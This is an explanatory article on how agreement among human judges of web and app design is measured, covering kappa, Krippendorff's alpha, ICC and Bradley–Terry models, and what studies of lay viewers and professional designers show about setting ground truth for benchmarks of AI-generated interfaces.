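# Rater agreement on visual design quality, and how to set ground truth when judges disagree

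## What does it mean for design judges to agree, and how is agreement measured?

Rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same things independently reach the same answers. Researchers measure it wherever they have to rely on human judgment, from medical diagnosis to the coding of newspaper articles. They also rely on it to assess visual design, meaning the look and arrangement of a web page or app screen. Agreement about design has mattered more in practice since language models began to write whole interfaces from a sentence or two of instruction. This is because developers who want to know whether one model's pages look better than another's generally ask people, who often disagree.

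Suppose someone requests a home page for a bakery, two models each produce one, and five people pick the better page. Three choose the first page and two choose the second. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a recorded answer for each, so this case needs a single label. That label is its ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when the benchmark is used to score a model. By majority vote, the label is "first page." But if the population these judges came from splits 60–40 in favor of the first page, a new panel of five would prefer the first page only about 68% of the time. The label would therefore differ from the original in nearly one repetition out of three, even though the pages were the same.

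### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

Studies collect design judgments mainly through ratings and pairwise comparisons. In a rating task, the rater gives a single page a score. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had professional designers score web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including color and layout, and took the mean score as ground truth. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two designs for the same request and picks the better one. If "tie" is not an option, the comparison is a forced choice. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) used a forced choice with four answers, so that each designer marked one screen as "better" or "much better" than the other. They left out a neutral option to draw out even slight preferences. Raters comparing designs don't have to decide what a 4 means, but their choices don't show whether both designs are poor.

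Much of the demand for such labels comes from work on reward models. A reward model takes a request and the resulting page, and returns a number that should rise with human approval. Developers use that number to train a page-writing model or to choose among its drafts. A benchmark for reward models typically uses pairs of pages. The reward model scores both pages and earns a point if it gives the higher score to the page the label marks as better. Accuracy is the share of pairs that earn a point. A pair on which raters split 3–2 therefore counts as much as one on which they agreed 5–0. If the reward model gives the higher score to the minority's choice in a 3–2 pair, it earns nothing, even though two of the five raters chose the same page. How much that lost point matters depends on how closely raters agree.

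### Raw agreement and chance

For two raters, raw agreement is the number of items on which they give the same answer, divided by the number of items. With a larger panel some raters will agree and others will not, and Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe the usual solution, which is to count pairs of raters. If c people judge an item and nₖ of them give answer k, then

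agreement on the item = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

and raw agreement for the dataset is the mean over all items. The bakery vote comes to (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. So a vote with a winner on paper is one on which most pairs of raters disagree. It is in fact the lowest value that five people can produce on a two-way choice, and five people tossing coins would average 0.5 over many items.

Raw agreement can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters who answer at random match on half of two-way choices and a third of three-way choices. Chance agreement is higher when raters favor one answer. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two raters who guess in those proportions match 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing.

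Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the raw agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For each answer, the probability that both raters give it by chance is the first rater's rate of giving it times the second rater's, and Aₑ is the sum of these products. If there are two possible answers, and one rater answers "A" 30% of the time and the other 40%, then Aₑ = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. A raw agreement of 0.7 then gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Cohen's kappa handles two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by pooling everyone's answers before computing chance agreement.

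Krippendorff's alpha, the work of the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between answers drawn at random from the whole pool. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For plain categories, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0, and alpha is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha can be calculated when some answers are missing, and the analyst can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) calculates alpha for one table of answers from four observers and gets 0.743 when he treats the numbers as category names and 0.849 when he treats them as points on a scale.

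The *DesignPref* data show the correction at its simplest. On average, two of the designers picked the same winner in 62.4% of pairs. Their answers divided almost evenly between the two positions, so chance agreement was 0.5, and

(0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248

which is the value that Peng and colleagues report for both mean kappa and alpha. A figure of 0.25 sounds close to anarchy. It helps to translate it back: if every pair of screens divided the designers in the same proportion, 62.4% raw agreement would correspond to a split of about 75–25.

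### Why equal raw agreement gives unequal alphas

In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers give yes-or-no answers on ten items and agree on six. Of their twenty answers, fourteen are "no" and six are "yes". Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095, where 4 is the number of items they disagreed on and 19 (one less than the number of answers) corrects for small samples. If the twenty answers had split evenly between "yes" and "no", the same six agreements would have given an alpha of 0.24.

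The table below holds raw agreement at the 62.4% of *DesignPref* and changes only the mix of answers. It leaves out the small-sample correction.

| Mix of answers | Agreement expected by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.500 | 0.248 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.580 | 0.105 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.680 | −0.175 |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% tie | 0.360 | 0.413 |
| One third each A, B and tie | 0.333 | 0.436 |

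The last two rows don't on their own justify adding a "tie" button, because raters with more answers to choose from will usually match less often, and the gain from a lower chance level may not make up for that. When Peng and colleagues counted their four answers separately, raw agreement fell to 0.386. Raters chose the two mild answers about three quarters of the time, which puts chance agreement near 0.315, and alpha dropped to 0.104. This alpha treats votes of "better" and "much better" for the same screen as a complete disagreement, just like votes for opposite screens.

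In pairwise data, the mix of answers can depend on how the analyst codes the votes. If a study shuffles which page appears on the left, "left" and "right" votes will be nearly balanced. If the analyst recodes the same votes as "model X" and "model Y", and model X took 70% of them, raw agreement is unchanged, but chance agreement rises to 0.58 and alpha falls from 0.248 to 0.105. This happens because the raters' shared preference for model X now counts as chance agreement. Two studies can therefore report different alphas for equally consistent raters, and a reader cannot compare them without knowing how each study coded its answers.

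Agreement coefficients differ most when one answer is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that question was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846. Both figures are correct. Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer dominates, kappa comes close to measuring how well raters agree on the rare one. That is arguably the agreement that matters for a question such as whether a page has an obvious visual defect.

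### Scores, rankings and the gain from averaging

The common statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the designs rather than from the raters or error. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists six common versions. They differ in whether the same people rate every item and whether those people represent a larger population. They also differ in whether they describe a single rater's score, as ICC(1,1) does, or the average of k raters, as ICC(1,k) does, and this distinction causes the most confusion.

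Rankings need a different measure. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. If two designers rank four pages, there are six pairs, and if they disagree on the order of one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau depends only on order, so a harsh rater and a generous one can reach a perfect 1 without ever giving the same score.

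How much does averaging help? Charles Spearman and William Brown published the answer separately in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

rₖ = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r]

provided that the raters are interchangeable and their errors independent. In *AUV-Bench*, alpha averaged 0.368 over the eight aspects, and three designers rated each page. The formula gives 3 × 0.368 / (1 + 2 × 0.368) = 0.636, and the ICC that Deng and colleagues measured for the average of three was 0.637. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take seven designers per page and 0.9 would take sixteen, which is why few benchmarks get there. The five voters on the bakery pages, if they resemble the designers in *DesignPref*, produce a vote share with a reliability of about 0.62.

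The same ratings can look unreliable or respectable depending on whether reliability is measured for one rater or for the panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel's mean grade, both for the same annotators. The higher number means that another panel recruited in the same way would produce similar averages, not that individual raters agree more with each other. A reliable average also doesn't imply a clear winner, because a thousand votes can establish precisely that preferences between two designs are evenly split.

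### From votes to strengths

Agreement statistics describe a set of judgments as a whole. To get from votes to a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

In the model, a page of strength 3 beats a page of strength 1 in 75% of votes. If page A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 at each step and multiply to 9 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A beats C in 90% of votes, even if no rater compared the two. This means raters can rank pages using only a fraction of the possible comparisons.

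Reward models usually use the same equation in logarithmic form. The model's score for a page stands for log sᵢ, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one page wins. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. A 3–2 vote by itself fits a strength ratio of 1.5, or a score gap of about 0.41. A 5–0 vote by itself fits no finite gap, so only the other comparisons keep the estimate finite.

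The basic model needs an extension to handle ties. It also assumes that each page has one strength, which is the same for all raters. The formula gives the same 60% prediction whether each rater would choose the page 60% of the time, or 60% of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other page.

### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Papers that report an alpha often compare it with two cutoffs, 0.8 for good reliability and 0.667 (or 0.67) as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Both come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, a field in which researchers code texts to support scientific claims. According to Artstein and Poesio, an influential 1996 article by Carletta brought the cutoffs into computational linguistics, where they became pass marks. Krippendorff had been very cautious about the lower one. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex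 Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) quotes him calling it the "lowest conceivable limit", and by 2004 he thought even 0.8 was a low standard. A rival scale, proposed by Landis and Koch in 1977 and popular in medicine, labels anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". The designers' agreement in *DesignPref*, 0.248, is "fair" on that scale and far below Krippendorff's lower cutoff.

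The right cutoff for alpha depends on the task, because disagreement does more harm in some tasks than in others. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) derived a cutoff for people who time events in a video. They simulated 4,900 evaluators with known errors, worked out the largest error that could accompany each level of alpha, and set the cutoff from that. The customary cutoff of 0.8 was too lax for this task. All of their real evaluators scored above 0.9, but the new cutoff still rejected one for relatively high error.

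Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, call fixed thresholds unreasonably high for crowd labels on subjective topics, where the reliability of user preference evaluations is typically only 0.3 to 0.5. They propose instead to repeat the labeling with a second pool of raters, compute a kappa between the pools, and divide it by the geometric mean of the two pools' internal reliabilities. If each pool has an internal reliability of 0.25 and the kappa between them is also 0.25, the ratio is 1, which means that raters disagree a good deal, but no more between pools than within them. For a benchmark meant to represent designers in general, this seems more useful to know than whether 0.25 meets a threshold from 1980.

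How much disagreement is acceptable also depends on whether the labels will be used to train a model or test one. Artstein and Poesio discuss simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of whether a model could learn from the labels. Random disagreements did little harm, but systematic ones caused problems even in highly reliable data. Both kinds of noise do more harm in a test set, because each wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked wrong.

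A low alpha can have several causes, and the value alone does not identify which. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) lists a subjective task, unsuitable guidelines and poorly qualified raters, and recommends interpreting the value case by case. Alpha also compares one average with another, so very different datasets can have the same value. Braylan and colleagues show two datasets with an alpha of 0.33 that score 0.26 and 0.98 on their own alternative measure. The same can happen with forced choices between designs. Alpha is 0.25 if every pair splits 75–25, but also if a quarter of the pairs are unanimous and the rest split 50–50. Every majority label carries some information in the first dataset, while most labels in the second are no better than coin tosses. This is a good reason to follow Artstein, whose later chapter on annotation treats agreement studies as a way to explore patterns in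 the data and not merely as a test that labels pass or fail.

### Agreement and validity

Labels can be reliable, meaning consistent, without being valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Deng and colleagues found a cruder case in *AUV-Bench* and removed seven of their 51 designers because each had given everything the same extreme score, either 1 or 5. Two raters who always answer 5 have a raw agreement of 100%, but their scores give no information about any page. Chance correction reveals the problem because expected agreement is also 100%, which leaves alpha undefined.

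Agreement coefficients cannot detect some subtler failures. If guidelines tell raters to prefer the page with more white space, agreement will probably be excellent, but the labels will measure white space rather than design quality. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement in this way, as can tight deadlines, which push raters toward superficial judgments. Raters who talk until they reach a consensus will also agree, but their agreement is no longer evidence that another panel would have reached the same judgment, so Krippendorff requires raters to work independently. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the panel, for instance from whether people who use the winning page find what they came for.

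Artstein and Poesio hold that labels must be reliable to be valid, because when raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labeling scheme does not suit the data. This is reasonable for dialogue transcripts, but design raters may also disagree because they have different preferences and each reports theirs accurately. In that case, a 3–2 vote for the first bakery page is good evidence, though from a small sample, that people are divided about it, and should not be read as more than poor evidence that the page is better designed.

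## How much do ordinary viewers agree about how a website looks?

Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, asked lay viewers about the looks of websites long before AI models built any. They mostly collected ratings. At first each team wrote its own questions, so one asked whether a page was attractive and another whether it was beautiful or ugly. In 2004, Lavie and Tractinsky offered a standard scale in *Assessing dimensions of perceived visual aesthetics of web sites*. They began with 44 items and, after four studies, had ten items in two groups. "Classical aesthetics" concerns order, and its items ask how clean, clear, symmetrical, pleasant and aesthetic a page is. "Expressive aesthetics" concerns the designer's originality and includes items such as "creative" and "fascinating".

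In *Facets of visual aesthetics*, Moshagen and Thielsch (2010) objected that none of the ten items mentioned color and that one of them, "uses special effects", describes a page without evaluating it. Their own questionnaire, the Visual Aesthetics of Websites Inventory (VisAWI), asks raters how much they agree with 18 statements, such as "The layout appears too dense", on a scale from 1 to 7. It gives a total score and separate scores for simplicity, diversity, colorfulness and craftsmanship. To keep a site's content from affecting the ratings, Moshagen and Thielsch developed the items with German-speaking raters who looked at Finnish sites they could not read. The University of Wuppertal's *VisAWI* page now also offers a four-question short form.

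Moshagen and Thielsch report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the total score and 0.85 to 0.89 for its four parts. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to several questions rise and fall together, so 0.94 means that someone who likes a site's colors will usually also call its layout inventive and well structured. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it does not measure whether different people agree.

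Their data do contain an answer to that. In one study 512 volunteers each rated one of 42 German sites, which makes about twelve raters per site. The F ratio, which compares the variation between sites with the variation among raters of the same site, was 2.72 for the total score. From F and the number of raters n one can work out the single-rater ICC:

(F − 1) / (F − 1 + n) = 1.72 / (1.72 + 12.2) ≈ 0.12

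The site accounts for about 12% of the variation in individual scores, and the rest comes from the people, including how generously each person scores. For colorfulness, the site accounts for only 8%. The professional designers in Deng and colleagues' study also agreed least about color, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.328, compared with 0.431 for layout.

Moshagen and Thielsch conclude that VisAWI separates websites very well, because the best- and worst-rated sites lay 1.99 standard deviations apart. But with twelve raters each, 42 equally good sites would show a gap of roughly 1.2 standard deviations by chance. A later experiment gives stronger evidence. A professional designer made an attractive and a deliberately spoiled version of one health site, and 375 people each rated one of them. The average scores differed by 1.22 standard deviations, which means that a random viewer of the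 attractive version would give a higher score than a random viewer of the spoiled one about 81% of the time. In another experiment, with 78 people, only the color scheme differed. The colorfulness scores differed by 0.57 standard deviations, but the total scores differed by only 0.19, which could easily be chance. Lay viewers therefore agree fairly well about a deliberately spoiled page, but much less about ordinary websites.

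### What half a second of looking can predict

A second group of studies examined which features of a page drive its ratings. In *Predicting Users’ First Impressions of Website Aesthetics*, Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues (2013) showed 242 volunteers screenshots of websites for half a second each and had them rate the appeal of each from 1 to 9. Software estimated how colorful and how complex each of the 450 sites was. The estimates explained 78% of the variation in other volunteers' mean ratings of colorfulness and 65% for complexity. Neither kind of rating differed significantly by age, gender, education or country.

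Viewers agree less about whether they like a site. The set included 20 Webby Award nominees, which researchers often use as examples of good design. Their mean ratings ranged from 4.21 to 6.57, and the standard deviation of the ratings for a single site averaged 1.69. If the ratings are roughly normal, two random viewers of the same site would differ by 1.9 points on average.

Reinecke and colleagues' main result was that colorfulness and complexity, combined with demographic data, explain 48% of the variation in appeal. That figure also includes the contribution of separate terms for every site and every participant, which captured how popular a site was, for whatever reason, and how generous a participant was. In 2014 Reinecke and Gajos repeated the exercise in *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, with 39,975 volunteers, 430 sites and 2.4 million ratings, and reported the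 parts separately. The whole model explained 47% of the variation. Colorfulness, complexity and their interactions with age, gender, education and country explained 7 percentage points, and the terms for individual sites and people explained the other 40.

That 7% is compatible with a strong dislike of clutter. Appeal peaked at a complexity of 4.2 out of 10. The most complex 5% of sites scored 2.0 standard deviations below the peak according to the paper's text, or 1.4 according to its chart. The simplest 5% scored much closer to the peak. But most pages fall between these extremes, where complexity does little to predict what a given person will like.

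### Shared and private taste

If the page's measurable features explain so little, the remainder could be individual taste or plain inconsistency. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, addressed this problem for faces, with a method that needs each person to rate every item twice. It treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + rater + (rater × item) + error

The item term is how much more people in general like this face than other faces, and its variance is shared taste. The rater term is generosity, or how highly this person rates faces in general. The rater × item term is private taste, or how much more this person likes this face than the face's popularity and the person's generosity would predict. Error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

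The second rating makes it possible to separate the last two terms. If a viewer gives a 7 where the other terms predict a 5, the viewer may really like the site or may have clicked carelessly, and one rating isn't enough to tell which. If the viewer gives a 7 again a week later, and is just as consistent on other items, carelessness is a poor explanation. With generosity removed, the correlation between two people's ratings estimates the shared part, and the correlation between one person's first and second ratings estimates the shared and private parts together. The difference between the two correlations estimates the private part.

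For faces, the review *Facial attractiveness* attributes about 25% of all variation to shared taste, 25% to individual taste and 50% to changes within the same judge, so the stable part is split about evenly between shared and individual taste. Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer reached a similar estimate from an online test that, according to Medical News Today, drew more than 35,000 participants. They also tested twins and, as Neuroscience News reports in *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluded that differences in taste come mostly from experiences unique to each person, since even identical twins disagree.

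Press accounts say people agree "about 50 percent" of the time, which could be confused with raw agreement, where 50% on a two-way choice is chance. If two people's ratings are roughly normal and correlate at r, the probability that they rank a random pair of items in the same order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The review's 25% (r = 0.25) gives a probability of 58%.

People's tastes probably differ more for designed objects than for faces. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found high agreement about faces and natural landscapes, but more individual judgments of paintings and architecture. Each person's own judgments were about equally consistent in all four domains, so carelessness does not explain the lower agreement about art and buildings. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel worked, suggests that the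 features of art and architecture matter too little to most people's lives for their tastes to converge.

Figures from Reinecke and Gajos allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in website ratings reflects shared taste and how much reflects private taste. Their whole model explained 47% of the variation. Some of that comes from differences in how generously people rate, so shared liking for particular sites cannot account for more than 47%. The other 53% is a mix of private taste and error. Their volunteers rated every site twice, and the two ratings differed with a standard deviation of 0.7. This implies an error variance of about 0.25, less than a tenth of the spread among viewers of a single site in the 2013 study. Most of the 53% would then be private taste, and the private part would be at least as large as the shared one. The estimate probably understates error, since the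 second rating came minutes after the first and the analysis left out the 4.9% of rating pairs that were more than two points apart.

Individual taste may count for even more when the designs are alike. In the face studies, it counted for more when the faces were similar, as with beauty contestants, or when the judges came from mixed backgrounds. Two competent pages for the same request are likewise more alike than a random sample of web pages. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025), a benchmark of AI website builders, asked designers which project they would rather deliver to a client, not which they liked more, to try to limit the influence of personal taste.

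### Why averages repeat when people disagree

Mean ratings of websites can be almost perfectly repeatable even though individual viewers agree so little. Averaging over many people cancels private taste along with error, because one viewer's fondness for a page offsets another's dislike. The figures in the table come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the 12% in the VisAWI data. The last column gives the chance that two separate panels of the same size, from the same population, put a random pair of sites in the same order.

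| Raters per panel | Reliability of the panel's mean | Two panels order a pair alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 54% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 1,800 | 0.996 | 97% |

The bottom row is close to the scale of Reinecke and Gajos's study, which kept an average of about 1,800 pairs of ratings per site. With a standard deviation of 1.69, a site's mean rating has a standard error of 0.04 points, but two individual viewers differ by nearly two points on average. The top row somewhat understates agreement in pairwise comparisons, because the VisAWI figures treat differences in how generously people rate as disagreement, and those differences have no effect when one person compares two pages.

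Hönekopp found that researchers studying faces had mistaken the kind of figure in the middle column for a description of individuals. They computed Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of questions, which gives the reliability of the panel's mean, and took the high values as proof that people share a standard of beauty.

### Whose average?

A stable mean is also the mean of a particular population. Reinecke and Gajos estimated the levels of colorfulness and complexity at which appeal peaks for different groups:

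| Viewers | Preferred colorfulness (1–9) | Preferred complexity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Men | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Women | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Aged 31–40 | 5.6 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Aged 51 and over | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Less than high school | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| PhD | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest country | 3.6 | 2.5 (Russia) |
| Highest country | 7.6 (Macedonia) | 4.8 |

Country and education make the largest differences here, and gender makes a small one. The country results need some caution because participants read the instructions in English, 60% of those in the country analysis were American or British, and a country needed only 1,000 pairs of ratings to qualify, which about forty people could supply.

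These groups' ratings overlap a great deal. One of the sites that most divided men and women had a mean rating of 3.8 among women and 2.8 among men. If ratings varied as much as in the 2013 study, a random woman would rate that site higher than a random man would about two times in three, and this was an extreme case from 430 sites. Among the sites that most divided the youngest and oldest viewers, the largest gap shown was 1.8 points. With the same spread, a random viewer from the age group that liked the site more would rate it higher than one from the other group a little over three times in four. Adding demographic data produced a clearly significant improvement in the model's fit, as almost anything would with 771,083 observations, but the effect of demographics is only part of the 7%. However, the model allowed groups to differ only in their taste for color and complexity, so it would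 have missed a generational difference over typefaces, for example.

These differences are small for individuals, but they can change a study's conclusions. In 2013, Reinecke and colleagues found that people over 45 liked simple sites more than other age groups did. In 2014, Reinecke and Gajos found the opposite: preferred complexity rose after 40. They attribute the reversal to a more varied and, on average, less educated sample. If that is right, recruiting more people like those in the first study would have made its result more precise but would not have reversed it.

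## How much do professional designers agree with one another?

Studies published since 2024 suggest that professional designers often disagree about design quality, even though they learn rules about contrast, spacing and visual hierarchy (which parts of a page should catch the eye first) that most lay viewers never study. In most of these studies, two designers put a pair of designs in the same order about 55% to 65% of the time, while chance alone would give 50%.

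*DesignPref* is the most direct measurement of agreement, because every designer judged every pair. Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate four mobile screens from each of 100 written descriptions, then showed 20 designers all 600 pairs of screens that shared a description. They asked the designers for their personal preferences and told them to ignore placeholder text and missing images. If both screens seemed equally flawed, designers were to choose the one they would rather start fixing. Each designer took about 90 minutes, or nine seconds a pair.

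For *AUV-Bench*, Deng and colleagues recruited designers with at least three years in industry and assigned three of them to each of 1,395 web pages. Before scoring, every designer studied 40 example pages, one for each score from 1 to 5 on each of the eight aspects. The published agreement figures exclude seven designers who were removed for giving constant scores.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied the graphic design of posters, flyers, logos, presentations and social media posts. They recruited ten designers with four to ten years of experience through Contra, a network of independent creative professionals, and divided them into two panels of five. For each request, a designer compared images from four image generators in all six possible pairs, picking the better image in each pair on a single criterion. One panel judged aesthetic criteria such as color harmony, and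 the other judged how accurately the image followed a literal description. Each criterion had its own set of 80 requests.

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 Contra members compared and scored landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Four AI models each produced work for every request. For *UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), 12 designers provided about 1,200 ratings to refine and test a model that scores screenshots. The screens came from existing apps, design mockups and a language model, and all 12 designers judged the same ten pairs of screens.

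| Study | Raters per item | Items | Answers | Reported agreement | Two raters order a pair alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 20 | 600 pairs of mobile screens | Forced choice | Alpha 0.248 | 62% |
| Deng and colleagues | 3 | 1,395 web pages | Scores from 1 to 5 on eight aspects | Alpha 0.328 to 0.431 | 61–64% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 | Four images for each of 80 requests per criterion | Forced choices, combined into rankings | Mean tau 0.103 to 0.224 | 55–61% |
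| Hopkins and colleagues | 5 | Four landing pages per request | Preferences, and scores from 1 to 5 | Kendall's W 0.293 to 0.484 | About 55–65% |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 | Ten pairs of app screens | Pairwise comparison | 0.37 | About 69% |

The last column converts each result to a common scale, and some of the conversions are rough. Tau converts easily. For example, a tau of 0.224 means two designers put 61% of pairs in the same order. Tau also equals chance-corrected agreement when chance is set at one half, so it can be compared with the 0.248 from *DesignPref*. By that measure, the designers in *TASTE* agreed less than those in *DesignPref*, with an average tau of 0.15 over the nine criteria. The *AUV-Bench* percentages come from the same formula as the 58% for faces, and they describe two random pages rather than two pages for the same request.

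Kendall's W is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, but five raters who rank at random average 0.2, not 0. For five raters, the average correlation between two people's rankings is (5W − 1) / 4, so W values of 0.293 and 0.484 correspond to correlations of 0.12 and 0.36. In *TASTE*, a rank-based alpha of about 0.19 goes with a tau of about 0.16. Applying the same ratio to these correlations gives taus of about 0.10 and 0.30, which correspond to the 55% to 65% in the table. This assumes that Hopkins and colleagues computed W separately for each request.

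The 0.37 for *UIClip* is the highest single-choice figure but also the least certain. If one of the ten pairs had split 6–6 instead of 12–0, the coefficient would have been about 0.26, close to that of *DesignPref*. Peng and colleagues describe their own agreement as similar to that in *UIClip* and *UICrit*, a 2024 dataset of designers' ratings and critiques of mobile screens (3,059 critiques of 983 screens, according to Deng and colleagues). Agreement is harder to reach in written critiques than in votes, because two designers can both dislike a screen but name different faults.

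### One dataset, two papers

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Das and colleagues, 2026), which is about predicting a new user's taste from a few choices, repeats the *DesignPref* figures. It matches *DesignPref* in its 20 raters, 600 pairs, agreement figures and 1,378 written explanations, so these are the same judgments, not a replication. The paper also includes a new study with 12 other people, but each of them compared a different set of screens, so it gives no second estimate of agreement.

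The 2025 paper describes the raters as professional designers with at least a year of experience, but the latest version of the 2026 paper describes the same panel as a group of mixed experience, including students who had taken one course in interface design. The best-known figure for disagreement among professionals may therefore come from people with some training, only some of whom design for a living. Inexperience is still a doubtful explanation for the low agreement, since the designers in *TASTE* had at least four years of experience and agreed less.

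Haste doesn't explain it well either. The designers in *TASTE* earned about $90 an hour, compared with $15.55 in *DesignPref*, and those on the accuracy panel spent about 13 hours on 320 requests. That is about 24 seconds per comparison, including the time to read the request and learn the task. Designers in *DesignPref* spent less than half as long on each comparison.

### Close votes and clear ones

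The average agreement of 62.4% in *DesignPref* combines pairs on which designers mostly agree with pairs that split them almost evenly. The 20 designers split 11–9 or 10–10 on 106 of the 600 pairs (17.7%). If every pair divided the wider population of designers 75–25, average agreement would be about the same, but only about 4% of votes would be that close. It would also be about the same if designers were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and split 50–50 on the rest, but then about 37% of votes would be that close. The actual figure lies between the two, so the pairs must differ a good deal in how much they divide designers. A benchmark that gives every pair the same kind of label ignores this difference.

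Peng and colleagues also write that 28.5% of comparisons have "96% or more pair-wise disagreement". This can't literally be the share of rater pairs who disagree, because even a 10–10 split among 20 raters produces only 100 disagreeing pairs out of 190, or 53%. They most likely used a scale on which an even split counts as 100%. A 12–8 vote then scores 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, so the statement would mean that 171 of the 600 comparisons, more than a quarter, split 12–8 or closer. That is consistent with the 106 comparisons that split 11–9 or closer.

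In *TASTE*, where five designers judged each pair, the votes came out as follows:

| Vote | Observed | Five coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.25% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.25% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

The designers were clearly not guessing, and Zhu and colleagues rule out random ranking for all nine criteria. But in nearly half of the pairs, one designer's change of mind would have reversed the majority. The average majority held 74.1% of the votes, which sounds more comfortable than it is. A majority of five people cannot be smaller than 60%, and five coin tosses produce an average majority of 68.75%. (The paper's table of comparison data gives 62.5% for random raters, which is the share of 3–2 votes and not the average majority.)

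Agreement also varied with the type of screen. In *DesignPref*, two designers preferred the same design 72% of the time for forms, about 66% to 68% for lists, phone dialers and search screens, and only 54% to 57% for login, camera, media player and terms-of-service screens. If every pair of a given type split designers in the same proportion, 72% agreement would correspond to a split of about 83–17, and 54% to 57% to splits between 64–36 and 69–31. The exact order of the 20 types is not very reliable, because the average type has only 30 pairs, made from five descriptions.

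Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree about structured screens with one clear main action and disagree about complex screens with many functions. Forms and media players fit this account, but login screens do not. Designers disagreed about them even though they are among the most structured screens, and Peng and colleagues had expected them to vary less than social media feeds. Perhaps designers disagreed because two competent login screens may be so alike that neither is clearly better. This explanation is supported by a correlation of 0.774, across the 20 screen types, between how much designers agreed and how often they called one screen "much better". Visible differences in quality would produce both the agreement and the "much better" ratings.

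### Agreement about the winner and about the margin

Designers varied widely in how often they chose "much better." One chose it once in 600 pairs and another chose it 562 times. The answer is therefore a poor measure of the size of a difference unless the analyst knows which designer gave it.

This explains most of the drop in alpha from 0.248 for the winner to 0.104 for the four answers. Peng and colleagues (2026) report an alpha of 0.265 when the calculation treats the answers as steps on a scale, so that "better" against "much better" counts as a small disagreement and opposite verdicts count as a large one. The designers were no less consistent about which screen they preferred when asked about strength, but each had their own threshold for calling a screen "much better".

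Pairs of designers who often agreed on the winner also tended to agree on the four-way answer, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two kappas. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two designers who give the same four-way answer have also chosen the same winner.

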